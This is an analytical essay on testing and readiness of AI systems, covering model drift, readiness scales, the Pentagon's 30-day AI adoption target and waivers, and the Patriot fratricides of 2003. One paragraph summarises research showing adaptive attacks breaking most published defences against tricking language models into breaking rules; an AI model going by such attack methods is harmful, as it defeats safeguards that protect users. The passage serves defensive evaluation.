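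Everything around a model's weights changes. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, that share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

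Users complained about the decline, but Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected it. A customer's test would probably have missed it too, because at the initial rate only about two of a bank's 299 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and the model might have answered both acceptably.

Vendors also change models on purpose. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. These models are long out of date, but the lesson for testing still holds. A customer who asked for "GPT-4" without specifying a version could have had a test result from March that no longer applied in June. Asking for a fixed version avoids this problem until the vendor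 retires that version.

Performance can decline even when nobody changes the model or the software, because the world changes after the training data is collected. *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela et al., 2022) tested four standard types of prediction model on 32 datasets and found that performance declined over time in 91% of cases. Those models were much smaller than a bank's assistant, and a language model may cope better with new situations. But it still won't have information about a type of fraud that began last month unless someone supplies it.

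Attackers can study an AI system and adapt to its defences, which makes old test results less reliable. The conditions that can stop a diesel generator, such as cold weather, don't adapt in this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences had not changed, so the earlier results had mostly reflected how weak the earlier attacks were.

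A constant fault rate describes AI poorly, because faults probably cluster after an upgrade or when a new attack becomes public. The bank should therefore test after every change it knows about and keep the monthly test for unannounced changes.

The bank can estimate *r* from its own records, but slowly. If a single backup gets through a year of monthly tests without a fault, the bank can be 95% confident only that *r* is below about 0.25 a month, more than ten times the 0.02 in the worked example. It would need about 150 fault-free months to support 0.02 with the same confidence. Fifteen banks with similar backups could collect that many in ten months by sharing results, provided their backups didn't all depend on the same model.

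Shared dependence is also the main problem with keeping several backups. Extra copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and a vendor can withdraw every copy at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Choosing a rival vendor's model helps only partly, because different models can share weaknesses too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

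- Counterpoint: a rival's model still protects the bank against one vendor's outage or withdrawal, which is what Backup A is mainly for. Shared mistakes matter more if the bank wants one model to check another's answers.

The bank could borrow the NRC's ten-yearly test, in which a plant starts all its generators at once, and run it far more often. It would cut off the main vendor for an hour on a quiet Sunday and move all its customers to Backup A. That might reveal, for example, that both assistants log in through the same service, or that Backup A's vendor limits the number of requests per minute. Testing Backup A alone on a few hundred questions would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

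## Readiness scales written for AI systems

Engineers often use NASA's Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) to rate how mature a technology is. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974, and the agency adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. At TRL 1, researchers have a scientific finding and an idea for using it. At TRL 9, the technology works in actual operation as part of a larger system.

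A readiness level applies to a single design. The space shuttle's fuel cells were at TRL 9. If an engineer had proposed a major improvement to them, the new version would have started at TRL 1 while the old one stayed at 9.

### Why AI fits the scale poorly

Browne and Bailey argue that an AI system can reach TRL 7, meaning a prototype has worked in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their example is target-recognition software that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. Engineers can learn a good deal about a machine from one field demonstration because machines tend to fail in predictable, repeatable ways, but they learn much less about a model whose errors depend on input details that nobody thought to vary.

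TRLs also leave out the training data. A vision model trained mostly on desert scenes may struggle in a jungle, even if its developers have integrated it well into a vehicle. A single rating doesn't allow for test results going out of date either.

- Counterpoint: some of this is a complaint about lenient assessors. The NASA table reprinted in National Academies Press' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* has a separate description of each level for software, along with exit criteria. An assessor could refuse to award TRL 7 until the software had worked in fog.

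### Levels and gates for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents the most detailed adaptation. It has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, and a project must pass a review to leave each one.

| Level | Work | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Ideas, small experiments, simulated tests | Mathematics, scientific rigour, whether results can be reproduced |
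| 3–5 | Prototype code, trials on real data, handover to product teams | Software practice, data quality, privacy, security |
| 6–7 | Product-quality code, connection to existing systems | Legal compliance, data pipelines, test suites |
| 8 | Final form, under expected conditions | Every requirement, then a decision on whether and when to deploy |
| 9 | In use, with monitoring | Whether to send the system back to a lower level |

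The panel grows from just the head of the research team at Level 0 to a group representing everyone with a stake in the product by Level 8. Level 8 also calls for tests such as "shadow mode", in which the model runs on live data but its answers are not used.

Each project has a "TRL Card" that records its level, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. The published example is for software that helps pathologists find cancer in images of brain tissue. The software is at Level 4, with accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. According to the card, the production images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and the whole model must be retrained if the imaging source changes.

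A system's level is the lowest level of any of its parts. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin, 2020), an earlier version, set out the same rule, and the American C-ratings work in much the same way. If developers change any component of a system in use, the system must go back to Level 7 or earlier. This seems a clear improvement on a scale where a design keeps its TRL 9 indefinitely.

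Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven" and illustrate it with projects in fields including medical diagnostics and particle physics. These case histories show that teams can follow the process, but they can't show how the projects would have fared without it.

### Five gates for combat systems

Browne and Bailey keep the idea of staged progress but add five criteria for AI in combat systems:

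- Alignment: the system pursues its commanders' goals and stays within legal and ethical limits.
- Justified confidence: tests across many conditions, including deliberate attempts to break the system, support trusting it.
- Governance: someone is accountable for the system, monitors it and can shut it off.
- Data readiness: the training and test data match the mission.
- Human readiness: operators know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

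A system must meet a separate minimum standard on each criterion, so excellent test results cannot compensate for untrained operators. The paper favors having an independent team do the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic. It does not set numerical pass marks, though it says that a system that made things up in 10% of trials would not be ready.

A system might deploy with one criterion only partly met "due to urgent need", as long as commanders know about the shortfall and have a plan to limit the damage. Governance checks could also move faster in wartime, provided the essential ones remained. But a low score on alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment. Decision-makers would have to judge which shortfalls urgency can excuse.

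The 2025 paper does not test its framework on a real system, and recommends pilot programmes as the next step. Its forerunner, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), applied the same five criteria to hypothetical systems and found that the systems often fell short despite high TRLs. This illustrates how the two scales can diverge, but Browne, Pike and Bailey invented the systems and therefore chose their faults.

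### From "deployable" to "blocked"

A system's current condition can matter more than its stage of development. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes five states that a system can move between in either direction: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked deployment. "Escalated governance" means managers step in and limit the system's use.

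A score helps to decide the state:

score = *α*(1 − *F*) + *β*(1 − *P*) + *γ*(1 − *N*) + *δ*(1 − *S*)

*F* measures how much different definitions of fairness disagree about the system. *P* is the gap between demographic groups in false positives, and *N* is the gap in false negatives. *S* measures how sharply *F* changes when the operator moves the cut-off for a positive result. The four weights add up to 1, and Alsayed set them by judgment.

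The test case was face-recognition software, evaluated on a public set of face images called FairFace. Alsayed compared the original with two retrained versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Retrained on balanced batches of faces | 79.9% | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Retrained with extra weight on hard cases | 75.1% | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

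Balanced training improved accuracy by less than two percentage points but cut the false-negative gap between groups from 69 points to 42. An operator looking only at accuracy would have missed most of the benefit. The readiness state also depended heavily on the cut-off. In a separate analysis, cut-offs between 0.20 and 0.35 led to "blocked", and those between 0.78 and 0.90 to "deployable".

The scores need checking. With the published inputs, any weights that give the original version 0.48 give the balanced version at most 0.68, but its reported score is 0.71. Either the weights changed between versions or there is an error. The results also reuse earlier fairness analyses, and Alsayed acknowledges that the study did not evaluate the scheme in a fully real-time deployment.

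### Whether the institution is ready

A good model can still get stuck because the organisation receiving it is unprepared. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large, unnamed public school system.

One project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, to help identify those who need a referral. The team began developing a model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took more than six additional months, because each site had its own approvals and access arrangements. The other project analyses children's speech and reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. It grew out of an earlier plan that the team abandoned because the data weren't available. Before a wider rollout, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a formal route for referrals and a plan for changes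 of leadership, among other things.

The paper uses these cases to derive five things to assess in the institution: approvals and fit with daily work, access to data, capacity for human oversight, long-term funding, and legal compliance. The assessment places the institution in one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. Some gaps should stop a project, such as doubt about whether data can legally be shared. Others, such as too few trained operators, might still allow a small pilot.

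Legara and colleagues set no thresholds and say the framework is not a validated instrument. The two projects supplied the criteria, so they can't also serve as an independent test. Still, the six-month delay is useful evidence for anyone planning a backup, because it shows how much of the preparation can be unrelated to the model.

### RAIL: automatic ratings without an answer key

*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) combines several earlier scales, including that of Lavin and colleagues, into a single scale with nine levels. Because rating projects by hand is slow, it uses a panel of language models to assign a level from a written description of the project.

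One model finds the most realistic setting in which the system has worked and proposes a level. Six others each look for weaknesses in one area, such as data quality or the legality of using the data, and may impose a cap of 6 or 4. Ordinary program code then takes the minimum:

level = min(*l*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*)

Here *l* is the proposed level and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the caps, each set at 9 where a model finds no weakness. *ρ* is 7 for a system in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A "chief expert", also a language model, can lower the result but not raise it.

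The test used ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution, mostly about robotics and computer vision. One language model, Qwen3 32B, played every role. The researchers compared the panel with the same model working alone under three sets of instructions.

| Method | Average level |
|---|---|
| Original TRLs, one model | 4.7 |
| TRLs adapted for AI, one model | 6.2 |
| New scale, one model | 4.7 |
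| New scale, RAIL panel | 4.5 |

The researchers couldn't measure accuracy because no experts had rated the theses. They argue that an average of 6.2 must be too high because student projects rarely come close to deployment. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that 4.5 is right, since a program that gave every thesis a 1 would also avoid overestimates. An earlier automatic tool that they cite was compared with experts' ratings of eight real prototypes. It matched the experts exactly on four and came within one level on three more.

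On the new scale, the panel and the single model agreed on eight of the ten theses. On one of the other two, a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the single model gave a 5, but the panel's data-quality model found a sentence admitting that the real-world validation data were unbalanced and capped the rating at 4. RAIL treats missing information as neutral, so the cap would not have applied if the student had left that sentence out. This could reward developers for hiding problems if they knew that money or permission depended on the rating.

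### What a notice-time column would add

Suppose the brain-tissue software reaches Level 8 and two hospitals keep it as a backup. If their usual software fails, North Hospital needs the backup to take over within an hour, while South Hospital can wait up to thirty days. The model, data and staff training are the same at both, and a regulator has certified the software.

Lavin and colleagues' scale and RAIL's scale give Level 8 at both hospitals. The five combat criteria, adapted for a hospital, would also give matching results. Alsayed's state would be the same at both hospitals if the fairness tests gave the same results. The institutional framework may not distinguish the hospitals either. One of its indicators is whether a rollout fits the institution's calendar, but that concerns when a planned rollout can begin, not how quickly the hospital must respond to an unplanned call.

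Suppose each hospital has also had to replace its scanner with a different make. According to the card, the software needs retraining. South has time to retrain it after the call but North doesn't, so only South has a usable backup, even though the two had identical ratings.

None of these papers proposes a column for notice time, so what follows is inferred from their requirements. The owner would list each task, measure how long it takes, and finish in advance any that takes longer than the notice time. The six months for permissions comes from the school project, and the other times are invented.

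| Task | Time needed | North: one hour | South: thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get permission to use patients' images | 6 months | Before the call | Before the call |
| Retrain for a different scanner | 14 days | Before | After |
| Train the pathologists | 5 days | Before | After |
| Test on the hospital's own slides | 3 days | Before | After |
| Confirm the software version and scanner | 10 minutes | After | After |

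The notice time must also be long enough for all the tasks left until after the call. South could test the software, retrain it and test it again in 20 days while also training its pathologists. A second retraining and test would bring the total to 37 days, so South has time for only one failed test.

North needs a tested version for every scanner it might plausibly borrow. Its advance work also needs expiry dates, as the generator tests do, because trained pathologists leave and scanners change.

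The column could also set the lowest level at which a system may wait. South could leave the software at Level 7 if the remaining tests fitted into its thirty days, whereas North would need Level 8 all year. As in NATO's tiers, both systems would have to meet the same final standard, but the short-notice system would need a higher maturity level while on standby.

The "time needed" column is the weak point because its estimates, like the National Guard's recovery times, need to be checked in a timed rehearsal. The permissions row is the same for both hospitals. If South delays that paperwork because thirty days sounds like plenty, on the day of the call it will have a Level 8 system that it isn't allowed to use, and its only quick option will be to request a waiver.

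## The Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models

On 9 January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth created a US military board that can grant waivers for AI. He did so in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can be in service within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this 30-day target as a primary criterion when choosing models.

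Strictly, Hegseth ordered an arrangement that makes it possible to switch to a new model within 30 days. Critics tend to describe the order as requiring every unit to switch to every new model by then, which it does not.

He also wants to eliminate "blockers". His list covers data sharing, authorisations to operate (decisions that a system is secure enough for a government network), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The inclusion of testing could mean that obstacles are holding it up or that testing is itself an obstacle. The last item, "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", favours the second reading.

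The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under the department's head of research and engineering. It can waive "non-statutory" requirements (those not set by an act of Congress) and refer other obstacles to higher officials for a quick decision. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that US law requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions, so some testing should still be required after any waiver. The department's own rules presumably set many of the details, such as how many trials a system needs and whether each update needs new ones.

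The department doesn't appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has ever waived a test. It is also unclear what the board requires in exchange for a waiver. Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, quotes Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University's law school as observing that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls for waivers. Even under the unenforceable US banking guidance, a bank that skips validation is supposed to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

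### A clock that starts at release

The department has in effect already decided to use leading models that don't exist yet, so its notice time starts on the day a model is released. Thirty days was more than enough for the bank's Backup B, but Hegseth gave no figure for how long the Pentagon's tests take.

This urgency is also planned. New models arrive every few months, so testers can write the questions, label the images and set the pass mark beforehand, even though they can't examine a model until its developer hands it over.

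Military testers might be able to start before a model is released. A separate executive order of 2 June 2026 asks some AI companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. That order is mainly about cybersecurity, and military testers may have no part in the review. If they did, they would have 60 days to test a model instead of 30.

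Waiting also does less harm here than in the bank's outage, because the old model stays in service during the tests. In the first section's inequality, *D* was the harm from each day without the system, which for the Pentagon is only the harm from using the old model for another day instead of the new one.

An intelligence unit might use a model to flag urgent messages (all the numbers here are invented). The old model misses 50 a day and the new one would miss 40, so each day of testing adds 10 missed messages and a 20-day test adds 200. Testing cuts the chance of a serious hidden fault from 6% to 1%. If such a fault would cause 10,000 missed messages before anyone noticed, testing prevents 500 on average, and the unit should wait. If it would cause only 2,000, testing prevents 100, and the unit should switch immediately.

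So the right answer depends on the use. But Hegseth set the same 30-day target for all uses, from office work to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a military target and striking it.

- Counterpoint: the gap between old and new can be large. In cyber defence, attackers may be able to use a new model on the day of its release, and a month with the previous one could be expensive. Hegseth's case seems strongest here.

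### The argument that delay is riskier

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech the same month that the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks". Shyam Sankar of Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps US forces choose targets, defended the board in an article for the Hudson Institute. He blames thousands of internal rules for the department's slowness. His argument has some merit, although Palantir sells to the department and stands to gain from faster buying.

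Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise the strategy at length in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, but agree that many of the old barriers had to be removed. They say a single authorisation to operate takes 12 to 18 months. Claude Opus 4.5 will be 14 months old when Anthropic retires it, so an 18-month approval would finish after the model was retired.

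Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives several cases from other military programmes, and they don't all support the same side:

- The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent request. It flew a year later, but development and assessments continued until 2019. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. Six years of checks failed to meet the urgent need and didn't prevent the accidents, though there might have been more without them.
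- The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones fairly quickly under a programme called Replicator. Limited early testing left them unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine, where they performed poorly.
- THAAD, a missile defence system, failed tests for years after its 1992 contract. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system entered service in 2008.

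THAAD is awkward for anyone who sees speed and testing as simple opposites, because the haste seems to have made the programme slower.

Hegseth offers feedback from use as a substitute for advance testing. He wants operators to try new AI in the field and report within days, so that developers can send out fixes quickly. Ukraine takes a similar approach to drones. It has cut testing and approval from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

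That works when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. A soldier can usually see that a drone has crashed, but an analyst who reads a fluent summary can't see that the model left out an important report, so she has no reason to stop using the model.

Commanders may also refuse to use AI systems they don't trust. In 2024, during the fighting between the US Navy and Yemen's Houthi forces, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a defence official, blames a lack of doctrine and training. Test results from conditions like the ship's might also have helped.

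### What the June memorandum added

On 5 June 2026 the White House extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies through NSPM-11, which orders the supply of frontier models "without delay". NSPM-11 replaced an earlier presidential memorandum on the same subject. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it keeps the earlier memorandum's language on human accountability but drops its multi-layered reviews before deployment.

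Agencies must still use "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to ensure, among other things, that AI systems are reliable and secure. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, test results should stay valid for longer, because vendors won't be able to replace a tested model without telling them.

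NSPM-11 sets no 30-day deadline for deploying new models. Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires agencies to deploy them within a month, but they seem to have confused it with the January memorandum. The president wants agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies. An agency head may make an exception but must report it within 30 days, which is the only 30-day limit in NSPM-11.

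On paper, those exceptions have better safeguards than the Barrier Removal Board's waivers. Each one lets an agency keep an unwelcome supplier for at most a year, and the agency must reduce the risks and supervise the work more closely. The January memorandum doesn't set these conditions for officials who want to skip a test.

NSPM-11 also sets several deadlines that matter for testing. The table lists them, along with one set in January, when Hegseth gave seven showcase projects six months to produce their first demonstrations.

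| Step | Due in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations of the January projects | 9 July | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| Computing roadmap, which should include an AI test range | 3 September | Unclear |
| Standard test methods, sent for White House review | 3 October | Unclear |
| Start of work on a "Strategic Reserve" | 3 October | Unclear |

Agencies could have met the deadline without announcing it, because officials may classify the test methods, which are due for review before any publication. The test range is less certain because it depends on money from Congress, even if a roadmap includes it.

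The Strategic Reserve will consist of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems when needed. It does not involve keeping spare AI systems ready.

Congress has had similar trouble. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 provided for a testing "sandbox", an evaluation team drawn from several offices and a body to oversee AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

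The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". The Pentagon has been reducing those means.

### Fewer testers and old results

In May 2025, before he issued the AI strategy, Hegseth shrank the independent Pentagon office that oversees the testing of weapons and other equipment in realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry say that he cut its staff roughly in half and allowed seven days to do it. Steckler puts the staff cut at nearly 74% and the budget cut at 80%. The two staff figures may cover different groups, for instance with or without contractors. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

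The Responsible AI Office, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, has taken on some of the work. It began writing clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

The department also has more to test, because on 1 May it increased the number of AI companies on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each of the eight released a model every three months, testers would have 32 models to test each year. Testing each model for ten uses would take 320 evaluations a year.

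Kane and Chaudhry say that the department relies on the vendors' own benchmarks. This is a conflict of interest, but even an honest vendor would have trouble testing its model well, since it may not have the classified images or message traffic that the model will have to handle.

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a George Washington University law paper, similarly argues that the January memorandum relies more on the discretion of the officials who buy AI while retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking their numbers. It also objects that waivers make basic oversight negotiable. It focuses mainly on the integrity of government buying, which can suffer even if every model works.

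The critics' most concrete evidence concerns Maven. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August 2026, called these 2024 figures the most recent public test data.

These figures are weak evidence about Maven today. It may have improved a lot since, or it may do worse in places where nobody tested it. According to Steckler, Maven has mostly used computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that picks out objects in images, and has only recently added large language models such as Claude. The 60% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to the models that the 30-day target covers.

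The newer figures measure speed. Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. No public figure shows how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

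The department doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly. The closest it came was when a senator questioned Hegseth about military AI and he replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

Human review is a real safeguard if the reviewers have enough time and some independent information. But 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock, so the time a reviewer can spend on each depends on how many people share the work. The department could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many reviewers it has and their error rate.

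### Approving the route in advance

Kane and Chaudhry don't want to return to 18-month approvals. They distinguish two checks that are easily confused. The first is whether the software would endanger the network it runs on, which an authorisation to operate settles. The second is whether the software does what its vendor claims, and how it fails. They would speed up the first by making provisional approval the default for models that change often, but would keep the second separate and never relax it.

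*Continuous authorisation* is a way to approve system updates faster. Traditionally, officials review one fixed version of a system, and a major change can require another review. Under continuous authorisation, they examine the process that produces the updates, including how developers scan their code, who can release it and how staff watch for intruders. Updates from this process can then go live without a fresh review, provided the monitoring continues and finds nothing wrong.

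Congress has written this approach into law, along with reciprocity, under which one part of the military accepts another's approval. Practice is well behind the law; Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported an authorisation in under six months. On 27 October the department's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks. The study is meant to assess, among other things, whether a common or reciprocal authorisation is feasible, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

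For now, a new model can probably meet the 30-day target only if it runs on an already approved platform or someone grants a waiver.

The Army has started to automate the security review through Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). A software company submits its code to a sealed-off Army test environment, which checks it against the Army's security standards almost immediately. The company can do this before it bids for a contract and fix any problems early. The Army plans to add frontier AI models to help analyse the results. David Wright, an Army software architect, said the aim was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to give companies faster feedback.

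If the Army keeps to that, Gatekeeper is a good example of changing when a check happens without changing its standard. But it checks only security, so a model could pass every scan and still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

Approving the process also works less well for models than for ordinary software. An ordinary update changes some of the code, so testers can concentrate on the functions it affects. A new model may behave differently on any task, as GPT-4's customers found in 2023, so somebody has to test what it does however carefully the company delivers it.

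A new software instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, does cover performance. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes its main rules. Each part of the department must work out the risks of every AI-enabled capability for its particular use. It must verify before deployment that the results on performance benchmarks are good enough, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Software teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test their software.

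The requirements are sensible, and the record of versions would help a later tester work out whether old evidence still applies. But each part of the department decides what is good enough. The instruction is the department's own rule, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it.

In March 2026 the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for the missing government-defined benchmarks and a tool for running them on newly released models. ExecutiveGov reported that the project, Mystic Depot, should produce tests that are hard for vendors to game and that cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. It should also measure whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. The call for proposals is still far from a working test, but a working test would do much to end the reliance on vendors' benchmarks.

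### What a stricter bargain would need

With benchmarks like these, the department could do most of the slow work before a model appears. The division below builds on the tests that Kane and Chaudhry recommend, but its details are invented.

| Check | Before release | In the 30 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | Approve the platform and the update process | Scan the new version |
| Accuracy | Label 1,000 recent images for each task and have analysts attempt them | Run the model on the same images |
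| Resistance to attack | Assemble a team of attackers | Let them design attacks for this model |
| Human review | Measure how many of the current model's errors operators catch | Repeat with the new model at full working speed |
| Fallback | Rehearse a return to the old model | Keep the old model running |

Labelling the images takes the most labour. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 100, the margin is about seven points, which could hide a serious decline. The department has to keep the images away from vendors and replace them regularly. A computer can then run the accuracy test in an afternoon, leaving most of the month for the attackers and the operators.

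The Pentagon has adopted parts of this, but it does not yet require stricter advance checks in return for speed. Gatekeeper moves security checks earlier but, by the Army's account, does not change the requirements. The September instruction calls for performance checks before deployment, but nothing in Harper's account indicates that they are tougher for a unit that wants a model in 30 days than for one that can wait a year. The Barrier Removal Board can speed up a programme that hasn't prepared any tests.

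A real bargain would let a unit use the 30-day route for a task only if it already had a current, independent test for that task. Until then, the unit would keep using the old model. Translating foreign newspapers might qualify within weeks. Identifying targets would take longer, and autonomous weapons need separate approval under Directive 3000.09 anyway. Commanders who wanted new models quickly would then have a reason to push for better tests, whereas at present their quickest route may be to ask for fewer tests. The department would also have to rebuild some of the testing staff it cut in 2025, because a unit that wrote its own test to qualify for the fast route would be tempted to make it easy.

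## Weapons with autonomous functions: waivers and interim approvals

Patriot, an American air-defence system, can detect, classify and fire at an incoming missile with very little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar after his instruments identified it as hostile, but nobody was hurt.

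Nobody had rushed Patriot into service, and the US Army had already used it in the Gulf War of 1991. But it must work at short notice, because a crew may have only about a minute to stop a missile after seeing it.

### Why a Patriot battery fired at a Tornado

Britain's Ministry of Defence published the main findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The board described roughly this sequence:

1. As the Tornado descended towards its base, Patriot's software compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
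2. The battery sent out the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query.
3. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.
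4. The crew thought that a missile was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. But their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The classification criteria were also generic, covering many kinds of anti-radiation missile, and the board thought the Army should have narrowed them to fit the threat from Iraq.

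Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the loss of the F/A-18 in *Army of None* (2018). A Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired on its own and hit the F/A-18.

In a January 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had done well against missiles but criticised its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, its poor links to other units and its heavily automated operation. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, has added evidence about what testers knew before the war.

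| Fault | Where it lay | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable IFF | Equipment | Many training exercises had shown it, according to the Defense Science Board |
| Aircraft classified as missiles | Software | Operational tests had shown it, according to Hawley |
| Criteria too broad for Iraq | Settings | The Army could have narrowed them before the war |
| Missing communications equipment | Deployment | The battery knew that it hadn't arrived |
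| Too much trust in the software | Training | Instructors had taught crews to trust it |

The crews seem to have contributed least to the problem, since they mostly did as the Army had trained them. More testing would not have helped much with the first two faults, because the Army already had evidence of them. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the IFF problem had never been properly fixed.

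Whether the settings were acceptable depended on how crowded the sky was. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false.

If testers flew 100 friendly aircraft past the same software on a test range, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a mistake, by the same arithmetic as for standby equipment. That is too many to fly, so testers would need recorded or simulated air traffic, preferably as dense as the traffic in the coming war.

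### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements". Its list of their causes, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted at the time, includes three that were involved in the loss of the Tornado: malfunctions, degraded communications and failures in how people and machines work together.

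The department revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The 2023 version requires the following of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons:

- Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator.
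- After a later change to the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work.
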